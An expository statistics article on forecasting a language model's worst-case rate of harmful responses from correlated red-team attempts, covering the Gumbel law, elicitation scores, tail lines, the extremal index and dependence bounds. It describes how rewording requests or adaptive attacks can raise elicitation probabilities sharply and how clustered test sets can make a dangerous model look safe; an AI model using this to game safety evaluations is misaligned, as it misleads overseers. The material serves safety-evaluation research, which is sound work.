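# How well the Gumbel law estimates one AI model's worst case from correlated red-team attempts

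## What is estimated, and how the Gumbel law is used to estimate it

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out how it fails. A red-teamer, who may be a person or another AI model, sends a query written to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent, and a person or a program then grades the response. An attempt consists of one query, its response and its grade. The harmful goal behind an attempt is called its request, and many attempts can pursue the same request in different words.

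Red teams make thousands of attempts, occasionally millions, but people send language models billions of queries a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Anyone who approves a release therefore wants to know how bad the worst attempt will be among many more attempts than the red team could test. The Gumbel law is a standard tool for estimating this. It comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Its textbook version assumes that attempts are independent, but red-team attempts often share templates, targets and authors. How much this worsens the estimate depends on the kind of dependence among the attempts.

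### A clean test and a large deployment

Suppose a red team makes 3,000 attempts and none succeeds. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a rule of thumb to surgeons who have not yet seen some complication: after n cases without it, the upper 95% confidence limit for its probability is 3/n. The same rule puts the limit for the red team's attempts at one in 1,000, so if the deployed model faced a million similar attempts, a thousand could still succeed. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million attempts without a success.

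A clean test, meaning one with no failures, is good evidence that a model doesn't have a common failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. For rare failures, a clean test provides little evidence. With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.77 between a harm rate of one in 1,000 and a rate half as high, where a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. Both results assume roughly independent trials. If failures are rarer still, the test set probably contains none of the prompts that cause them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chat model whose refusals are likely to fail on only one prompt in every 100 million. A red team that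 tried a million prompts would most likely find none of these, but ten billion prompts in deployment would include roughly a hundred.

Pass/fail grades discard useful information, because a refusal gets the same grade whether the model would have complied once in twenty repeats or once in twenty million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore used the elicitation probability p, the chance that a response sampled for a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. It varies continuously and is often above zero even for queries that look safe. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with safety training, 313 plainly worded harmful requests with no attack technique. When they generated one response per request by always taking the most likely next token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000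 responses per request, 74.0% got at least one.

Measuring p by sampling thousands of responses per query is slow, so Jones and colleagues mostly computed the probability of one specific harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of saying the same thing. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results, which took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. Their estimates also show that p depends on the exact wording of a query. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an elicitation probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst of 25 innocent-looking rewrites.

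### Three quantities that people call the worst case

Suppose users send n queries, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities, max pᵢ. It measures how reliably the most effective query works.

The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n attempts succeeds when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − pₙ).

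The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability p of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the aggregate risk is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their tests that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

Security engineers often want a different quantity, the highest elicitation probability over all possible inputs, including strings that no user would type by accident. Extreme value theory can address this only if someone first specifies a distribution of inputs, because its theorems concern random draws. Even then, the draws include only inputs that the distribution can produce. Optimised search is the natural tool for finding the highest value over all inputs, but Jones and colleagues note that it can find failures too rare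 to matter in practice. It can also miss failures by searching in the wrong place or stopping short of the optimum.

So extreme value theory bears directly on worst-query risk, and it helps with aggregate risk because the most likely failures usually come from the top of the distribution. In both cases, the result applies to a model together with a distribution of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue this for the attack success rate, the figure that most red-team studies report. They treat the rate as an estimate and argue that it is unclear what it estimates until the red team specifies which responses count as success, which distribution the requests come from, and what the attacker may do, including how many tries each request gets. They examine a published comparison in which one attack method scored 0.89 using the best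 of 392 sampled responses per request, while another scored 0.31 using only one. That difference in tries can greatly change the score by itself. A query that succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on a single try succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², which is about 0.98.

A forecast of the worst case has the same weakness. Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation set (the m queries the red team tests) and the deployment set (the n queries the forecast covers) come from the same distribution and differ only in size. If real attackers draw from a harsher distribution, the calculation below still produces an estimate, but it describes the wrong population.

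### The largest of n independent draws

Give each query a score, and let F(u) be the chance that one score is at most u. The largest of n scores is at most u only if all of them are, and for independent draws the chances multiply:

P(maximum ≤ u) = F(u)ⁿ.

The chance that the worst of n queries has an elicitation probability above τ is exactly 1 − F(τ)ⁿ for every n. Angell and colleagues use this formula with F estimated from the evaluation set, which works while that set contains high enough elicitation probabilities. It breaks down when n is much larger than m. The estimated F equals 1 everywhere above the highest elicitation probability tested, so the formula's result is zero for anything worse than what the red team has already seen. Estimating the chance of a worse result requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

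Here the theory has a strong result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Subtract a suitable centre from the maximum, divide by a suitable width, and let n grow. If the rescaled maximum settles down to a proper distribution (the theorem does not promise that it will), there are only three families to which that distribution can belong. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2020), in *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, set them out by the tail of a single score:

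| Tail of a single score | Limit law for the rescaled maximum | Tail index ξ |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy: the density falls as a power, x^(−1−α) | Fréchet, exp(−z^(−α)) for z > 0 | 1/α, above zero |
| Unbounded but lighter than any power, such as exponential or normal | Gumbel, exp(−e^(−z)) | 0 |
| Bounded: the density ends at an edge as a power of the distance, (edge − x)^(β−1) | Weibull, exp(−(−z)^β) for z < 0 | −1/β, below zero |

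Only the upper tail of the score distribution determines which law applies, so two models with the same average score can fall under different laws. The laws lead to very different forecasts. When n grows tenfold, a Fréchet-type maximum grows by a constant factor, the maximum of exponential scores grows by a constant amount, and a Weibull-type maximum moves slowly towards the highest possible score.

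The Gumbel law takes three lines to derive for an exponential tail. Let a score exceed u with probability e^(−u), so that

F(u)ⁿ = (1 − e^(−u))ⁿ.

Now put u = log n + z (logarithms here are natural ones). Since e^(−log n − z) equals e^(−z)/n,

F(log n + z)ⁿ = (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ → exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows.

The centre, log n, is the score that one draw in n exceeds. The width is 1 for every n. At z = 0 the law equals 1/e, about 0.37, so the maximum exceeds log n about 63% of the time.

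For normally distributed scores the limit is the same, but the centre grows only like √(2 log n), and the width shrinks as n grows. Majumdar and colleagues warn that convergence to the limit laws is extremely slow in general, so the limit may be a poor approximation at the sample sizes red teams use.

### The elicitation score and the tail line

An elicitation probability cannot exceed 1, which is awkward for a law that has no upper bound. Jones and colleagues therefore rescale it to the elicitation score

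ψ = −log(−log p),

which is 0 at p = 1/e and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The scale squeezes small probabilities together. Each step of about 1.1 in ψ cuts −log p to a third, so a single step leads from one in a million to one in a hundred, the next from there to 0.22, and the one after that to 0.60. This is why a model can look safe over most of the scale and then turn dangerous within one or two steps.

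Write S(ψ) for the share of queries in the distribution that score above ψ. The forecasting method assumes that high scores have an exponential tail, which makes the logarithm of this share a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

This is the tail line. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, set S equal to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

(Jones and colleagues printed the equation with log n − b, which is a sign error; Schwarzer and Niekum print the correct form.) Converting the score back to a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk, exp(−e^(−Q(n))).

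To fit the line, the forecaster sorts the m tested queries by score, assigns the i-th highest the share i/(m + 1), and runs an ordinary least-squares regression on the ten highest-scoring points. The extrapolation relies entirely on these ten points, which, with 1,000 tested queries, cover shares from about one in a hundred to one in a thousand.

Jones and colleagues support the straight tail by analogy with the scaling laws of language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing effort. Picking the best of n queries is a crude kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p may behave the same way. This analogy justifies little more than trying the line. There is a firmer argument for queries that almost always succeed. Near p = 1, −log p is nearly 1 − p. If the density of elicitation probabilities behaves like (1 − p)^(c−1)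 there, for some positive c, the share of queries scoring above ψ is proportional to e^(−cψ), so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line against ψ with slope −c. But most queries tested on a safety-trained model have small p, where this argument does not apply.

A forecast from the line can also be poor even when the Gumbel law applies. The law only requires log S to be nearly straight close to each level, but the forecast needs one slope to hold all the way from m to n. Schwarzer and Niekum list normal and lognormal scores among those whose log S is not straight, although the maximum of either follows the Gumbel law in the limit. For standard normal scores, the slope of log S is about −2.7 at the one-in-100 level and −5.0 at the one-in-a-million level. A line with the first slope would put the one-in-a-million score at 5.8, but the true value is 4.8.

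According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the evaluation set must also contain the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. If one of these kinds is too rare to appear among the m evaluation queries but common enough to appear among the n deployment queries, the fitted line doesn't account for it, and the forecast will be too low, possibly by a lot. In experiments on language models, forecasts have still often been within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk.

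### A worked example

In this invented example, a red team fits a tail line with slope a = −2, and one query in 100 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to p of about 0.011. Solving log 0.01 = −2 × (−1.5) + b gives the intercept b = −7.605, so one query in n scores above (log n − 7.605)/2.

| Number of queries n | Score that one query in n exceeds | Elicitation probability at that score | Aggregate risk from the top 1% of queries alone |
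|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.50 | 0.011 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | −0.35 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.64 | above 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 0.87 | above 0.99 |

In the top row, a red team that stopped at 100 queries would typically have found none that works more than a few percent of the time. In the bottom row, the best of 100,000 queries from the same distribution is forecast to work nearly 90% of the time on the same model.

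The example also provides a check on the sign. The misprinted formula would give the one-in-100 query a score of 6.1 and an elicitation probability of 0.998, which contradicts the figure the calculation started from.

The estimate depends heavily on the slope, which has to be fitted to ten noisy points. With the same one-in-100 query but a slope of −4, the one-in-100,000 query would have p of about 0.45 instead of the 0.87 in the table.

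Even if the fitted line is exact, the highest score will vary around the value it predicts, Q(n). For independent queries, the highest score follows a Gumbel law with centre Q(n) and width 1/2 (in general −1/a). The worst-query risk then falls between 0.09 and 0.73 nine times in ten among 1,000 queries, and between 0.78 and 0.97 among 100,000. A developer who wants a safety margin should use a high quantile of this distribution, since the maximum exceeds Q(n) more often than not.

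The last column comes from averaging p along the line. The top hundredth of queries contributes about 0.0009 expected failures per attempt, so a thousand attempts give about 0.93 expected failures and a 61% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues instead simulate the whole distribution. They draw random queries and take each one's elicitation probability from the evaluation set, or from the tail line if the query is rarer than one in m. In the example, aggregate risk is close to 1 at 10,000 queries, even though the best single query still fails a third of the time.

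### Where independence can fail

The formula for the maximum of n scores multiplies n probabilities together, which is correct only if the draws are independent. In their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues made the draws independent by giving a model one fixed instruction for each harmful request and sampling 100,000 queries from it separately. Ordinary red-teaming does not work this way, and dependence can enter in at least four places.

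All attempts are made against the same weights, the learned parameters of the model, so a weakness that one attempt exploits is also present for every other. Sharing weights does not by itself harm a forecast about one fixed model, because p is then a fixed function of the query, and independent queries have independent scores. Shared weights do matter when the forecast has to cover an untested model, such as the next version, or when the red team pools results from several models.

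Shared templates are a bigger problem for the forecast. Red-teamers usually fill a few patterns with different requests rather than write each query from scratch. Queries from one template tend to score high or low together, so a thousand of them may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. In deployment, this clustering tends to make the highest score among n queries lower than it would be if the queries were independent. Theorists often summarise this effect with a single number, the extremal index. Clustering also makes the line fitted to the evaluation set less certain, because the ten highest scores may all come from one template that happened to work well.

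Sending the same query 1,000 times doesn't change its elicitation probability p, so the repeats add nothing to worst-query risk, but they raise the chance of at least one success from p to 1 − (1 − p)^1000. Rewording the request is a less extreme case. Angell and colleagues found that rewrites can shift p by orders of magnitude. But the rewrites all have the same goal, and the model's safeguards may be much stronger for some goals than for others.

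Some attackers learn from earlier attempts, keeping what worked and varying it. Each attempt then depends on everything before it, and later attempts no longer come from the same distribution as earlier ones. If the search works, F shifts towards higher scores as the attack goes on, so a tail line that fits the first thousand attempts perfectly can still be too low for the next thousand. Jones and colleagues restricted their misuse tests to attackers who do not adapt, and left adaptive ones to later work.

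## Limit theorems for weakly dependent attempts

The Gumbel law does not require strict independence. If the dependence between attempts fades quickly enough with distance, the largest of n scores still follows one of the three classical laws, and often the only change is that a smaller number replaces n. Most of these results are for sequences in time, so distance at first means the number of positions between two attempts in the red team's log.

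### The block argument

Suppose the correlation between attempt i and attempt j falls off as e^(−|i−j|/L), where L is the correlation length. Attempts much further apart than L are then practically unrelated. Majumdar and colleagues use a heuristic argument from physics to handle the case where L is much smaller than n.

Cut the sequence into n/L blocks of L attempts each. Attempts inside a block may depend on each other strongly, but attempts in different blocks are mostly far enough apart to count as independent. Now write down the highest score in each block, y₁, y₂ and so on. The highest score of all is the highest of these block maxima:

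max(x₁, …, xₙ) = max(y₁, …, y_(n/L)).

The block maxima are nearly independent and share one distribution, so the theorem for independent draws applies to them. The limit law must therefore be Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull.

Which of the three limit laws applies depends on the tail of a single block maximum. Majumdar and colleagues point out that finding this tail is still a strongly dependent problem, although one can often guess the tail without solving it. A block maximum exceeds u at least as often as one score does, and at most L times as often. So if single scores have an exponential tail, the tail of the block maximum falls at the same exponential rate, and only the factor in front can change.

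Majumdar and colleagues check the argument on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which describes a randomly jostled particle on a spring:

dx/dt = −μx + noise.

For a particle on a spring with constant μ, the correlation between its positions at times t₁ and t₂ decays as e^(−μ|t₁−t₂|), so L = 1/μ. One can work out the distribution of the maximum exactly, and for long times it is the Gumbel law, as the block argument predicts. For times well below 1/μ, the whole path fits inside one block, and the average maximum grows like √t, as it would without the spring. For times well above 1/μ, it grows like √(log t)/√μ, the same √(log t) growth as the maximum of independent normal draws.

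### Leadbetter's two conditions

The block argument can be proved under two conditions, which Leadbetter (1983) calls D(uₙ) and D′(uₙ) in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*. Both concern a stationary sequence, whose statistics are the same wherever you start reading, and a level uₙ that rises with n. An attempt that scores above this level is called an exceedance.

D(uₙ) requires distant stretches to be nearly independent at high levels. Pick any attempts from an early stretch and any from a later one, with a gap of at least l positions between them. Let A be the event that none of the early attempts exceeds uₙ, and B the same event for the later ones. Then

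|P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)| < α(n, l),

where α(n, lₙ) goes to zero for some gap lₙ that is a vanishing fraction of n. Since only events of this form matter, D(uₙ) is much weaker than the usual definitions of fading dependence. Two distant attempts may be related in their ordinary scores as long as their very high scores are not.

D′(uₙ) requires exceedances to come singly:

n × [P(x₁ > uₙ and x₂ > uₙ) + … + P(x₁ > uₙ and x_(n/k) > uₙ)] → 0,

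where n goes to infinity first and then k. The left side is roughly the expected number of pairs of exceedances that lie within n/k positions of each other.

If both conditions hold, the maximum has the same limit law as for independent draws, with the same centre and width. If only D(uₙ) holds, any limit law still belongs to one of the three families, but high scores may cluster, which shifts the maximum.

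Leadbetter's proof shows how clustering enters. Let λ be the expected number of exceedances among the n attempts, and let g(λ) be the limiting chance that there are none. Cut the sequence into k equal stretches. Each one expects λ/k exceedances, and because the stretches are nearly independent, their chances multiply:

g(λ) = g(λ/k)^k for every k.

The only positive, nonincreasing functions that satisfy this are g(λ) = e^(−θλ) with θ ≥ 0. The chance of at least one exceedance in a stretch is at most the expected number of exceedances in it, λ/k. Therefore g(λ) is at least (1 − λ/k)^k, which tends to e^(−λ) as k grows, so θ is at most 1.

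### The extremal index

The number θ is the extremal index. For independent attempts the chance of no exceedance is F(u)ⁿ, or about e^(−λ), so a sequence with extremal index θ has

P(Mₙ ≤ u) ≈ F(u)^(nθ),

where Mₙ is the largest of the n scores. The n dependent attempts have about the same maximum as nθ independent ones, and nθ is the effective number of attempts for the purpose of the maximum.

In the simplest example, a log contains exact copies of every attempt, k of each, so its n entries hold only n/k different scores. The maximum of the log is the maximum of those n/k scores, so P(Mₙ ≤ u) = F(u)^(n/k) and θ = 1/k. *Some variations on the extremal index* (Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example without copies, in which each score is the largest of three consecutive independent draws. One very high draw then produces three high scores in a row, and θ = 1/3.

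In both examples, 1/θ is the average number of exceedances in a cluster. Buriticá and colleagues define clusters in general by cutting the sequence into blocks and counting the exceedances in each block that has any. Under mild conditions the average count tends to 1/θ, although *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) cites a counterexample. Leadbetter cites sequences whose extremal index is 0 and one sequence that has no extremal index.

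For the Gumbel law, θ has a very simple effect. Raising the law to the power θ gives

[exp(−e^(−z))]^θ = exp(−θe^(−z)) = exp(−e^(−(z − log θ))),

which is the same curve, moved by log θ. Since θ is at most 1, log θ is zero or negative and the maximum moves down. On the original scale the shift is log θ times the width of the law. The shape and the width stay the same.

In the running example, the width is 1/2 and the forecast score for 100,000 independent queries was 1.95, or an elicitation probability of about 0.87. If θ is 0.1, the shift is ½ × log 0.1 = −1.15. The forecast score drops to 0.80 and the elicitation probability to about 0.64, the same values forecast for 10,000 independent queries.

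| Extremal index θ | Average cluster size | Independent queries with the same maximum | Forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50,000 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.24 |

Mild clustering hardly matters, because the maximum depends on the logarithm of θ. Clusters averaging two queries lower the forecast by 0.05. Clusters of 100 make a dangerous model look fairly safe, so a forecaster needs good evidence to claim a θ that low.

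The θ in this correction is that of the deployment set. If a red team writes its attempts by filling in fifty templates while the public writes queries from scratch, the evaluation set will have a much lower θ than the deployment set. Multiplying n by the red team's θ would then make the forecast too low.

The correction also applies only to worst-query risk. In the earlier example of a million one-in-a-million queries, the aggregate risk stays at 63% even if there are only 100,000 different queries, each sent ten times, because the model generates a new response each time. Replacing n with nθ would wrongly reduce the estimate to about 10%.

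Red-team attempts are rarely stationary, since some parts of a log are more repetitive than others. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) replaces the constant θ with a function θᵢ, which can be read as the extremal index at position i. If a forecast uses one θ throughout, that θ is a kind of average over positions.

### Berman's condition for normal scores

If scores are normally distributed, clustering disappears in the limit under a very weak condition, which Simeon Berman found in 1964. Let rₙ be the correlation between two scores that are n positions apart in a stationary sequence. If

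rₙ log n → 0,

the maximum follows the ordinary Gumbel law with θ = 1. Exponentially fading correlations satisfy this for any correlation length. So do some correlations that fade very slowly: *Measures of Serial Extremal Dependence and Their Estimation* (2013) gives the example of fractional Gaussian noise, where the correlations can add up to infinity. A correlation that never fades violates the condition, because a constant times log n grows without limit.

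Two normal scores are rarely both extreme unless they are perfectly correlated. If two scores have correlation 0.9 and one is in the top hundredth of its distribution, the other is also there about 54% of the time. For the top millionth, the figure is only about 26%, and it keeps falling towards zero as the level rises, so exceedances of a high enough level usually occur alone.

The block argument's n/L is only an order-of-magnitude rule for the effective number of attempts, so it can differ from the number implied by Berman's condition. With L = 10, the first is n/10 and the second is n. For normal scores, dividing n by L lowers the centre of the maximum's distribution by roughly log L/√(2 log n). This shift tends to zero as n grows, so the choice between the two numbers makes little difference to the estimated height of the maximum. It still changes where the maximum falls within the Gumbel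 law, because the law's width is about 1/√(2 log n) and the shift therefore remains about log L widths however large n is.

The n/L rule underestimates the number of independent draws because it counts each block as one, although the score has several chances to reach a high level within a block. In the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck solution, dividing the exact rate at which the particle first passes a high level by the chance that one normal draw exceeds that level gives about (t/L)u² independent draws over time t, where u is the level in standard deviations. At four standard deviations, each correlation length therefore counts as about 16 draws. In a sequence of separate attempts, a block of L attempts can't count as more than L draws. Once u² is much larger than L, every attempt counts as a full draw, which is Berman's limit. But u² is only about 2 log n, so when the correlation length is long, even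 the largest realistic n can be too small to reach this limit.

Hsing, Hüsler and Reiss (1996), in *The Extremes of a Triangular Array of Normal Random Variables*, worked out an extremal index for finite n. They let the correlation between neighbours approach 1 as n grows, so that clustering survives in the limit. They then applied the resulting formula to sequences in which each score is a fixed multiple of the one before plus independent noise. With a multiple of 0.9, L is about 9.5:

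| Attempts n | Effective number by the n/L rule | θ by the finite-n formula | Effective number by the finite-n formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.314 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 105 | 0.530 | 530 |
| 50,000 | 5,268 | 0.671 | 33,550 |

The index climbs towards Berman's value of 1, but slowly. Rootzen (1981), in *The Rate of Convergence of Extremes of Stationary Normal Sequences*, found that the error from treating a normal sequence as independent shrinks roughly like n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)), where ρ is the largest correlation between any two scores. For ρ = 0.9 the exponent is only about −0.05. When Hsing and colleagues also simulated 1,000 scores with a multiple of 0.7, the independence formula was off by up to 0.085 in the probability of some events, and the corrected formula by at most 0.035.

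At longer correlation lengths, the n/L rule and Berman's limit are both far off. With L = 100 and n = 100,000, the finite-n formula gives a θ of about 0.15, while the n/L rule gives 0.01 and Berman's limit gives 1.

All of this relies on the normal distribution as well as on the correlations. Buriticá and colleagues compare two sequences in which each value is again a multiple φ of the one before, plus noise. With normal noise, the absolute values have θ = 1. With noise from Student's t distribution with α degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail, they have θ = 1 − |φ|^α. For φ = 0.9 and α = 4, that is about 0.34, even though the correlations at every distance are the same as with normal noise.

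For red-team scores, the extremal index θ could stay below 1 or tend to 1 as the level rises. Suppose a query's score is the strength of its template plus an independent contribution from its wording, and both have exponential tails. If template strength has the slower-falling tail, a very high score usually comes from a very strong template. Other queries from that template then have a good chance of scoring high too, so θ stays below 1 however high the level. If the wording contribution has the slower-falling tail, a very high score usually comes from a lucky wording that the template's other queries don't share, so θ tends to 1. Both cases are compatible with the same correlation, so a measured correlation can't determine θ.

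### Attempts that have no order

For most red teams, the distance between two queries in a log is a poor measure of how closely they are related. Two queries from one template are closely related even if a thousand others separate them, and neighbouring queries may have nothing in common. Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon (1989), in *Two Moments Suffice for Poisson Approximations*, give a bound that does not require the queries to be ordered. It is called the Chen-Stein bound, after Louis Chen and Charles Stein, whose earlier work it builds on.

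For each attempt i, choose a neighbourhood Bᵢ that contains i itself and the attempts on which its score may depend. Let sᵢ be the chance that attempt i scores above u, and let λ be the sum of all the sᵢ, which is the expected number of exceedances. The bound has three terms:

- b₁ is the sum of sᵢsⱼ over all attempts i and all j in Bᵢ. It grows with the size of the neighbourhoods.
- b₂ is the sum, over all i and all other attempts j in Bᵢ, of the chance that i and j both score above u. It measures clustering.
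- b₃ measures how far attempt i still depends on attempts outside Bᵢ. It is zero if there is no such dependence.

For the largest score, as *Coherence of high-dimensional random matrices in a Gaussian case* (2021) writes it out, the bound is

|P(max ≤ u) − e^(−λ)| ≤ min(1, 1/λ) × (b₁ + b₂ + b₃).

If the scores follow the tail line, e^(−λ) is the Gumbel law, because λ = n·e^(au+b) = e^(a(u − Q(n))). The inequality therefore bounds how far the true distribution of the maximum can be from the Gumbel forecast for independent attempts. It holds for every finite n, even if the attempts have different distributions.

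Suppose 100,000 queries are built from 2,000 templates, 50 from each, and queries from different templates are independent. The neighbourhood of a query is its own template, so b₃ = 0. If u is chosen so that λ = 1, each query exceeds u with probability 1/100,000. Then b₁ = 100,000 × 50 × (1/100,000)² = 0.0005, which is negligible.

The result depends on b₂. Let q be the chance that a second query from a template exceeds u, given that the first has. Each query has 49 others in its template, so b₂ = 49q. If q = 0.001, b₂ is 0.049, so the chance that no query exceeds u is within 0.05 of e^(−1) ≈ 0.37, and the independence formula is good enough. If q = 0.1, b₂ is 4.9, and the bound is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. As a rule of thumb, the bound is useful only if each exceedance comes with, on average, well under one other from the same template.

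If q is too large, one can count templates instead of queries. Arratia and colleagues recommend this whenever a single index can represent a whole cluster. To find the longest run of heads in coin tosses, for instance, they count only the tosses at which a long run begins, which makes b₂ zero. In the template example, suppose that a template with any exceedances has ten on average. The expected number of templates with an exceedance is then 0.1. Since the templates are independent, the chance that none has an exceedance is about e^(−0.1), or 0.90, whereas the independence formula for queries gives 0.37. The extremal index at this level is 0.1, which follows from the template structure without treating the queries as a sequence.

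Neighbourhoods can also overlap, which no single ordering could represent well. If a red team puts each of 500 requests into each of 200 templates, a query is related to the 499 others with its template and the 199 others with its request. Its neighbourhood has 699 members, counting itself, but b₁ is only 0.007 at λ = 1. The clustering term becomes 499 times q for a shared template plus 199 times q for a shared request. Sharing of either kind can spoil the approximation, so varying the templates while reusing a few requests does not remove the problem.

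The method fails if some quantity affects all attempts, such as a weakness common to everything the red team tries on a newly trained model. Every neighbourhood then contains every attempt, so b₁ equals λ² and the bound is uninformative at the levels where the maximum usually falls.

### The direction of the error

For positively dependent attempts, the independence formula overstates the maximum in deployment. Slepian's inequality makes this precise for normal scores. Take two sets of n normal scores with mean zero and the same variances, and suppose that every correlation in the second set is at least as large as in the first. Then

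P(first maximum < u) ≤ P(second maximum < u) for every u,

in the form that *Pre-freezing transition in Boltzmann-Gibbs measures associated with log-correlated fields* (2017) gives. If the first set is independent and the second has correlations of zero or more, the second tends to have the lower maximum. Rootzen starts from an identity that shows why. It writes the difference between the two probabilities as a sum over pairs of scores, in which each term is the pair's correlation times a positive quantity.

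Slepian's inequality does not hold for random variables in general, but shared templates can be handled without it. Suppose that the s queries from one template are independent once the template's strength T is fixed, and let F_T(u) be the chance that any one of them scores at most u. The chance that all s score at most u is then the average of F_T(u)^s over templates. Because x^s is convex, this is at least the s-th power of the average of F_T(u), which is the chance for s independent queries. So for any distribution of scores, queries from shared templates are at least as likely as independent ones to all score at most u. For more complicated structures, *A note about Domination and monotonicity in disordered systems* (2016) points to association. Random variables are associated if any two increasing functions of them have a covariance of zero or more, and their maximum then tends to be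 no higher than that of independent copies. Scores that are sums of independent contributions from template, request and wording are associated.

Negative dependence, which might arise if a red team deliberately avoids repeating itself, can raise the maximum, but for normal scores the possible increase is tiny. *Stochastic Domination of Gaussian Maxima by the Regular Simplex* (2026) proves that among all sets of n standard normal scores, the maximum is stochastically largest when every correlation equals −1/(n−1). One can build such a set by taking n independent scores, subtracting their average from each, and rescaling very slightly. With 100,000 scores, the average is typically about 0.003 away from zero, so the maximum moves by about that much.

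For any score distribution and any dependence between attempts, the chance that at least one attempt exceeds u is at most λ. The independence formula gives 1 − e^(−λ). At λ = 0.05, the bound is 0.050 and the formula gives 0.049. If a developer plans for a level that the formula gives a 5% chance of being exceeded, dependence in deployment can therefore raise that chance only slightly, as long as the tail of a single score is right.

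Dependence causes problems mainly through that last proviso, because the red team has to estimate the tail from its own evaluation set. When queries are dependent, the share above a given level is still correct on average, but it varies far more. Suppose a red team tests 1,000 queries and looks at a level that one query in 100 exceeds. If the queries are independent, it will find about ten exceedances, and the chance of finding none is about one in 23,000. If the set consists of 100 different queries with ten near-copies of each, the expected number is still ten, but the chance of finding none is 37%. A red team that found none would conclude that the tail is much thinner than it is.

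Clustering also distorts the slope of the tail line, which is fitted to the ten highest scores. Leadbetter notes that clustering changes the distributions of the second-highest, third-highest and lower-ranked scores in a more complicated way than it changes the distribution of the maximum. Replacing n with nθ corrects only the deployment side of the forecast.

The running example shows how much larger the evaluation error can be. Suppose the red team knows the one-in-100 score exactly and estimates the slope from the average amount by which ten scores exceed it, the most efficient method for an exponential tail. If the ten scores are independent, the reciprocal of the slope has a standard error of about 32%. The forecast for 100,000 queries is 0.87, with a range of 0.66 to 0.95 when the reciprocal varies by one standard error in either direction. If the ten scores are really two scores with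 five near-copies of each, the standard error is about 71% and the range is 0.20 to 0.99.

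## Limit theorems when all attempts share a common factor

The theorems for weak dependence require most pairs of attempts to be almost unrelated. They do not apply if one random quantity, a common factor, affects every attempt, because then even attempts that are far apart in the log or use different templates are related. The common factor could be the general strength of a model's safety training or a weakness in a filter that every query passes through.

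### A factor that never averages out

In the simplest case, the scores are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each score is the sum of a shared part and a private part:

X_i = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·Y_i,

where Z and all the Y_i are independent standard normal variables. Each X_i is then a standard normal variable too. Since Z is the same number in every score, it comes out of the maximum:

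max X_i = √ρ·Z + √(1−ρ)·max Y_i.

More attempts change only the second term. Its centre rises slowly and its spread shrinks towards zero, but the first term keeps a standard deviation of √ρ however large n is.

The largest of n = 100,000 independent standard normal scores has a mean of about 4.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.27. When ρ = 0.2, the factor √0.8 reduces these to about 3.9 and 0.24. The shared term has a standard deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45, so the maximum has a mean of about 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. It lies between 3.1 and 4.8 about 90% of the time, a range whose lower end is almost a full point below that for independent scores (4.0 to 4.9), while the upper end is nearly the same.

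The shared factor can also determine the shape of the limit law. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) considers scores x_i = v + y_i, where v is a shared random number and the y_i are independent. If the largest y_i settles close to a predictable value, the maximum score minus that value has the same distribution as v in the limit. Since v can have any distribution, strongly dependent scores have no short list of limit laws like the three for independent scores.

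When the tail line is straight on the scale of the elicitation score, the maximum follows a Gumbel law whose width stays the same as n grows, so a shared shift v adds to the Gumbel variation without replacing it. In the running example, the forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 0.87. It falls to 0.68 if a common factor lowers every score by 1, and rises to 0.95 if the factor raises every score by 1.

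A common factor can change the spread of the scores instead of their level, and then the correlation coefficient does not detect it. Biroli, Larralde and colleagues (2023), in *Exact extreme, order and sum statistics*, study particles that diffuse independently along a line until a random event sends them all back to the origin at once. Given the time since the last reset, the positions are independent normal variables with mean zero. That time is the common factor, because all the particles are widely spread after a long wait and near the origin after a short one. The correlation between two positions is zero, although their squares are correlated.

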